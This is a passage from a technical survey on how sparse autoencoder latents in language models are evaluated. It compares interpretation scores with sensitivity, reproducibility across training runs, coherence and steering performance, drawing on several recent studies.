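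Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the same collection of tests without relying on this theory. Five runs of automated interpretation on one SAE, each with a different random seed, gave scores with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.02 gap between the ordinary and soft-frozen SAEs is barely larger, though the amount of noise may differ between the two studies.

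A repeatable score can still fail to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Random differences between training runs and checkpoints affected automated interpretation scores more than differences between variants did. Researchers who ran the test once could easily choose a variant that scored well by chance.

Chanin couldn't check automated interpretation against known features because artificial activations don't come with text to describe. Sparse probing doesn't need descriptions, so Chanin tested it on SynthSAEBench. With four latents per probe, its accuracy on single features correlated at 0.76 with MCC, the one-to-one measure of matching directions. With 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for nearly every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore be a useful guide to recovery,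 but it may not distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. It also starts from labelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how easy the latents are to describe.

### Latents that account for most of the activation

An average over randomly chosen latents gives the same weight to a latent that rarely fires as to one that is active in almost every sentence. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, take account of this by measuring each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation on an input:

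$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|} \right]$$

Latents' shares of the activation can be very unequal. In the median SAE tested, the 10 latents that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs, they accounted for over 30%.

Zhang and Wang also changed the interpretability test. A language model reads a latent's description and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the latent, rather than predicting whether it fires. The texts come from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range. Only a fully correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. On 80 artificial latents, they compared the correct description with one that swapped the triggers for middle and high activation. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but on tests based only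 on whether the latent fires, it scored higher for at most 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ranked the texts correctly for 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of questions about the rest. The gap was larger for some designs, such as BatchTopK, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the other three quarters scored between 65.2% and 69.9%. The gap was not significant for JumpReLU SAEs or for Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. On average, the gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire about equally often.

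An unweighted average therefore overstates how clear the most influential latents are, but usually not by much. The average over all four quarters is about 63.5%. Weighting the quarters by dominance would lower it by only 1.7 points, even if the most dominant quarter supplied all of the activation. For BatchTopK, the drop would be about 4.4 points. Weighting individual latents could make a larger difference if the few most dominant ones are much less clear than the rest of their quarter.

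The ranking test may also underrate sharply defined concepts, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a latent mixes several concepts. "Arabic script" precisely describes when a latent fires, but the judge can't use it to predict which of two Arabic texts will activate the latent more strongly. If the judge could identify the weakest of three texts but had to guess the order of the other two, it would get half of the rankings right. A graded concept such as anger might score higher, because the judge could rank texts by how angry they are.

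Zhang and Wang avoided this problem by training 210 SAEs on artificial data and checking, without a language model as judge, how often each latent fired only for a single known concept. The most dominant latents did worse here too. Their lower scores in SAEs trained on language models may therefore reflect actual mixing of concepts, although the artificial data may not closely resemble a language model's activations.

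Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such partners as the average active latent. In one pair, from an SAE for the small open model Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. They fired 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on the next word.

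Each latent in this pair has a fairly clear rule for when it fires. But if the shared direction is a single feature of the model, each latent detects only some of that feature's occurrences. Scoring each latent separately would not reveal this, because both could have accurate descriptions.

### Coherence without descriptions

The score in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* avoids written descriptions altogether. It treats a latent as monosemantic if the inputs that activate it also activate many of the same other latents. For two inputs with sets of active latents $B_1$ and $B_2$, the similarity is

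$$\frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|} .$$

The score for a latent is the average similarity between pairs of inputs that activate it. A latent counts as active if its value is above its own average in the training data. Suppose one image activates latents for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beak, feathers and tree. They share three of the five latents active in either image, so their similarity is 0.6. If the second image shows an aeroplane and activates wings, engine, runway and cloud, they share only one of seven, and the similarity is 0.14. A wings latent that fires on both birds and aeroplanes will tend to score lower than one that fires only on birds.

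The paper compares this score with an older one that uses an embedding model to measure how similar the activating images are. Some embedding models place nearly all images close together, which raises the older score for every latent. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, but 0.07 in DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. With DINOv3, where this distortion is small, the two scores correlated above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. All the tests used image models or models that combine images and text, so it is unclear how well the score would work on a text-only language model.

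Coherence could be misleading for some of the concepts that matter most here. Arabic script appears in news, recipes and poetry, so a latent that detected it perfectly might score badly because the other active latents would vary so much. A latent that merged two concepts could score well if they usually occurred together. Frequent co-occurrence also encourages merging, so the score may not detect the most likely mergers. However, the score does not depend on the skill of whoever writes the latent's description.

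### Real features that are hard to describe

A low interpretability score can come from a poor description of a simple latent. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to the characters "54", but whose description mentions years, times and numbers associated with events. They developed a notation that distinguishes exact strings, forms of a word and broader categories, and can restrict a match to a particular context. Descriptions in this notation were about as accurate as ordinary ones but much shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 139 for one of the two standard methods.

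Sometimes the person or model reading a latent's activating texts lacks the knowledge to see what the texts have in common. For example, one base64 latent looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues decoded its strings. An automated system that reads only the most activating texts might describe such a latent vaguely and give it a low score.

Other features may have no useful description on their own. Suppose a one-layer model learns to call the weather "harsh" on very cold or very hot days and "pleasant" in between. Temperature is a precise concept, and a person would naturally describe it with one number. But a feature at the end of this model can only raise or lower the scores of possible next words in fixed proportions. If its strength is $a$ and everything else stays the same, then approximately

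$$\frac{P(\text{harsh})}{P(\text{pleasant})} = C\, e^{a(\ell_h - \ell_p)} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\ell_h$ and $\ell_p$ are the feature's effects on the scores of the two words. As $a$ increases, this ratio can rise or fall, but it can't fall and then rise. A single feature whose strength follows the temperature therefore can't produce the pattern.

The model could use two easily described features, one for cold and one for heat. A more complicated relationship might need many features that make sense only in combination. An SAE that recovered them all perfectly would have several latents that seemed meaningless on their own. This argument applies most directly to features that affect the output without passing through further layers, because later layers could turn a single temperature feature into a more complicated effect.

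Larger SAEs may also learn real features that are hard to describe. Puri and colleagues suggest that their larger SAE scored lower on clarity because it divides concepts more finely, which makes precise descriptions harder to write. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, larger SAEs generally recovered labelled categories better. But the studies used different models, so they don't show that clarity falls while recovery improves within one model. A direct test would take concepts defined by a rule, such as first letters or countries, and compare how each matching latent's F1 and interpretability score change as the SAE grows.

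## Whether the clearest learned features are also the most reliable

A latent that is easy to describe may still not match any feature of the model. Clarity would be a useful guide, though, if clear latents tended to be better in other ways. Researchers have compared clarity with how reliably a latent fires, whether the latent reappears in a new training run, and how well it can steer the model's output. Most of the links they found are weak, and some may be explained by how often a latent fires.

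### How often a latent fires when it should

Suppose that 1% of texts are about volcanoes, and that a latent fires on half of these and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. In the interpretation test described in the last section, a judge sees 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 that don't. Only about 0.5% of the texts that don't activate it are about volcanoes, so most samples of 50 contain none. A judge who applied the description "volcanoes" perfectly would score about 0.998 on average, even though the latent misses half of the texts about volcanoes.

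Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for such gaps. They define sensitivity as the probability that a latent fires on texts similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they collect 15 short excerpts that activate it and have GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write ten similar texts. The latent's score is the share of new texts on which it fires, so the volcano latent would score about 0.5. They give the model the excerpts but no description of the latent. In early trials, adding a description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

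They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Most of the 2,061 latents they analysed had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 clearest latents, those with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Twenty-three of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Some of these low scores may be due to chance, because each comes from only ten texts. A latent that fires on 80% of suitable texts overall has a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Its chance of firing on two or fewer is below one in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23 lowest scores. The new texts could also have lowered some scores. Eight of the clear latents never fired, three of them possibly because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the latent, with no context before them.

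Tian and colleagues showed raters some of the texts that had failed to activate a clear latent, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts, without telling them which were which. The raters judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's activating examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real examples. At least one rater was an author of the paper, but the result still suggests that most failures came from the latents rather than the texts.

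Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretation score was 0.24. The true correlation may be stronger, since both measures are noisy and about two thirds of the latents had interpretation scores of 0.9 or more. When Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity and low interpretation scores, most looked interpretable, so their low scores were probably errors.

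Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The decline also appeared in seven other sets of SAEs, each with a different design, including Matryoshka. Absorption is a possible cause. According to Tian and colleagues, interpretation scores usually improve as SAEs grow, so the average latent can become easier to describe while failing to activate on more of the texts that fit its description.

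The comparison between dictionary sizes covers a smaller share of the latents in larger dictionaries. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when they shortened the text around the activating word. These made up 51% of the sample at 65,000 latents and 79% at a million. The decline in sensitivity persisted when they changed the cutoff for shortened texts, but the rarest latents' sensitivity remains unknown.

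High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that a latent recovers a concept chosen beforehand. If a latent fired only on the digits in base64 strings, GPT-4.1-mini would be given examples of those digits and would write more such digits. If the latent fired on all of them, its sensitivity would be 1, but its recall for base64 as a whole would be poor.

### Whether the same latent returns in another training run

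An SAE starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. If a latent matches a real feature, we would expect to find it in both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

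Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared 42% of their latents in TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. They also trained nine SAEs for Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all of them. Some latents must therefore reappear across runs far more reliably than others.

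Clarity explains at most part of this difference. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher interpretation scores on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its alignment with its partner in another run was only 0.10. The concept is about as precise as those in the tests with rules and lists. Paulo and Belrose picked this example to show that unshared latents can be clear, so it isn't evidence of how common such latents are.

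In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. The stable latents had higher interpretation scores, but their descriptions weren't the most rule-like. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

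These descriptions count against the hypothesis because sharply defined concepts were, if anything, more common among the latents that did not reappear. A program can check for a substring without any borderline cases, whereas the stable latents more often stood for constructions and broad groups of meanings. However, a language model may mention substrings when it finds no better pattern, so some of the latents described this way may not follow a clear rule.

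Reproducibility can also reveal failures that interpretation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the latents could still have high interpretation scores.

### Whether frequency explains the link

Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so frequency could account for the link between clarity and stability. For example, imagine an SAE with 1,000 common latents, of which 80% return in another run, and 1,000 rare ones, of which 30% return. If 700 of the common latents and 400 of the rare ones are clear, and clarity makes no difference within either group, then 62% of clear latents would return and 47% of unclear ones, entirely because of frequency.

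Frequency only partly predicts stability. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, the latents that fired most often appeared in every run and the rarest appeared in only one, but many that appeared in only one run fired more often than some latents that appeared in all nine. None of these studies reports whether clear latents reappear across runs more often than unclear ones that fire equally often.

Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for frequency when they tested how much the latents matter. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in how often the two kinds fire. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, so frequency isn't the only difference between them. Stable latents also had more very strong activations, which may help an SAE find the same direction again, as in Chen and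 colleagues' experiment with features of varying strength.

For sensitivity, the published correlations are enough to check whether frequency matters. The correlation between clarity $C$ and sensitivity $S$ after a linear adjustment for frequency $F$ is

$$\frac{r_{CS} - r_{CF}\, r_{SF}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CF}^2)(1-r_{SF}^2)}} .$$

Tian and colleagues found that $r_{CS}$ is 0.24 and $r_{SF}$ is −0.06. They don't give $r_{CF}$, but the adjusted correlation is at least 0.23 whatever its value. So among latents common enough to test, clarity predicts sensitivity about as weakly after this adjustment as before.

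### Stable mixtures and unstable matches

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic about reproducibility. They compare runs with MCC, using a second SAE's directions in place of the true features. TopK SAEs for language models reached about 0.80. Because this is an average, a large share of latents could still fail to reappear in a second run. For example, if 70% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80.

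Song and colleagues checked on artificial data whether agreement between runs reflects recovery of the true features. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and 16 latents, TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, and standard ReLU SAEs had 0.63. The agreement between runs followed the same course during training and ended at similar values. The two measures separated when the number of latents didn't match the number of features:

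| Features | Latents | MCC with the true features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same feature about equally well, and each run ended up with a different selection. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when recovery is good. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores exclude the many features that have no matching latent. SAEs for language models are probably closer to this second case, with fewer latents than features.

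Song and colleagues found that language-model SAEs with higher agreement across runs also had more similar descriptions of their latents. But similar descriptions can still be unclear or inaccurate. For example, two latents could both be described as "punctuation marks" even if neither fires reliably on punctuation.

A latent can appear in every run and still mix two features. In the earlier example, the best direction for B's latent was tilted because concepts A and B often occurred together. Any run that found the best solution would therefore reproduce the mixture. The usual threshold of 0.7 is also too loose to exclude mixtures. Even an equal mixture of two features at right angles would narrowly pass as a match for a latent in another run that represents only one of them.

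Even clearly defined features can be unreliable when several of them share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 perfectly defined features, 80 of them ordinary and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still located the plane fairly consistently, but they divided it up differently in each run.

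Similarly, few of the unstable latents in GPT-2 reappeared individually in another run, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run. An SAE might likewise preserve a curved concept, such as the circle of weekdays, but place its latents at different points on the circle in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

### Larger dictionaries and more training data

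Researchers can also test whether a latent persists in SAEs of other sizes. Peng and colleagues found that about 73% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents persisted in every larger one for Gemini, and 69% did for Nemotron. When they compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%, respectively. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts, but the study didn't compare persistence with clarity.

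These percentages may overstate how stable the latents are, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A latent's matches in two larger SAEs could each lie 45 degrees from it on opposite sides, and so be at right angles to each other. Such cases may be rare, but the test doesn't exclude them.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text and found matches for 26 to 59% of the directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, had matches for at most 15%. This suggests that SAE directions depend less on the training texts than principal components do. As with size, latents that were prevalent in both collections were the most likely to match.

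Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents across runs. This is compatible with persistence across sizes if a larger SAE keeps the common latents of a smaller one and adds many rare ones that vary from run to run. The models also differ, since Peng and colleagues studied only text-embedding models.

The amount of training data provides another comparison. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

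| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Interpretation scores didn't rise with training data in the same way. In some settings, the SAE trained on less data scored higher. In one ReLU setup with about 16,000 latents, the score was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. So an SAE's latents can become much more similar to those of a fully trained SAE while becoming hardly any easier to describe.

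Ghosh and colleagues' percentages aren't directly comparable with those from SAEs trained with different random seeds. Their SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which would make the latents easier to match. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, and this would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

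The choice of training data can also raise interpretation scores without improving the SAE in other ways. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations selected to be as different from one another as possible. These SAEs had higher interpretation scores than SAEs trained on randomly selected activations in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstructions generally preserved the language model's predictions less well.

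### Whether clearer autoencoders steer better

To steer a model, a researcher adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model writes. If the latent represents cakes, the model should start to mention them. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared interpretation scores with steering performance in 90 SAEs, which covered three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

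For each SAE, they steered with 100 latents and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the text expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A 0 on any question makes the score 0, so a latent cannot score well by making the model repeat "cake" endlessly.

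Wang and colleagues then calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every possible pair of SAEs. A pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher interpretation score also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Suppose three SAEs have interpretation scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Two of the three pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so $\tau$ is ⅓. A $\tau$ of 1 would mean that both scores rank the SAEs in the same order, and a $\tau$ of 0 would mean that there are as many concordant pairs as discordant ones.

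Across the 90 SAEs, the correlation $\tau$ between how clear an SAE's latents were and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the SAE with clearer latents steered better in about 65% of pairs. Sparsity may explain part of this correlation. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and −0.22 among those with an L0 of about 520.

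Many latents have little effect on what a model writes, so Wang and colleagues also selected latents by their effect on the next token. They amplified each latent and measured the change in $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the measure rises by ln 4, or about 1.39. They kept latents that changed the measure greatly in either direction, tested several subsets and used the one that steered best for each SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, still far below the maximum of 2.

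After this selection, $\tau$ fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224, so an SAE's interpretation score no longer clearly predicted how well its best latents steer. These results support Wang and colleagues' advice against choosing SAEs for steering by interpretability alone.

The results leave open whether clearer latents steer better than unclear ones. Each of the 90 data points is a whole SAE, and its interpretation score averages a broad sample of its latents, even when the steering score covers only the selected ones. The selected latents could be clearer than average in some SAEs and less clear in others. Clarity and steering could be closely related within a single SAE even though the averages are not.

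Poor steering is also weak evidence that a latent doesn't match a feature. A latent can detect a feature of the input accurately even if adding its direction has little effect on the output. And steering depends on the latent's decoder direction, which can be poor even when the interpretation score is high, as in the partly random SAEs.

### Concepts missing from the comparisons

All of these correlations have the selection problem, because a concept without a latent has no interpretation score, sensitivity or steering score. Repeated training runs give only a rough idea of how many features an SAE misses. The calculation resembles one that biologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If two SAEs each found $n$ features at random and shared a fraction $s$ of them, the total would be about

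$$N \approx \frac{n}{s} .$$

For Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, this gives 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features, of which each SAE would have missed 58%. The true number could be much higher, because some features may be too hard to find in any run. It could be lower, because some unstable latents are mixtures or different ways of dividing the same subspace.

Counting the concepts that SAEs miss could change the answer to whether clarity helps recovery. Suppose SAEs learned latents for 60% of clear concepts and 20% of vague ones, and all of those latents were equally sensitive, stable and useful for steering. A clear concept would then be three times as likely as a vague one to have a latent, but these studies would find no correlation between clarity and anything they measured.
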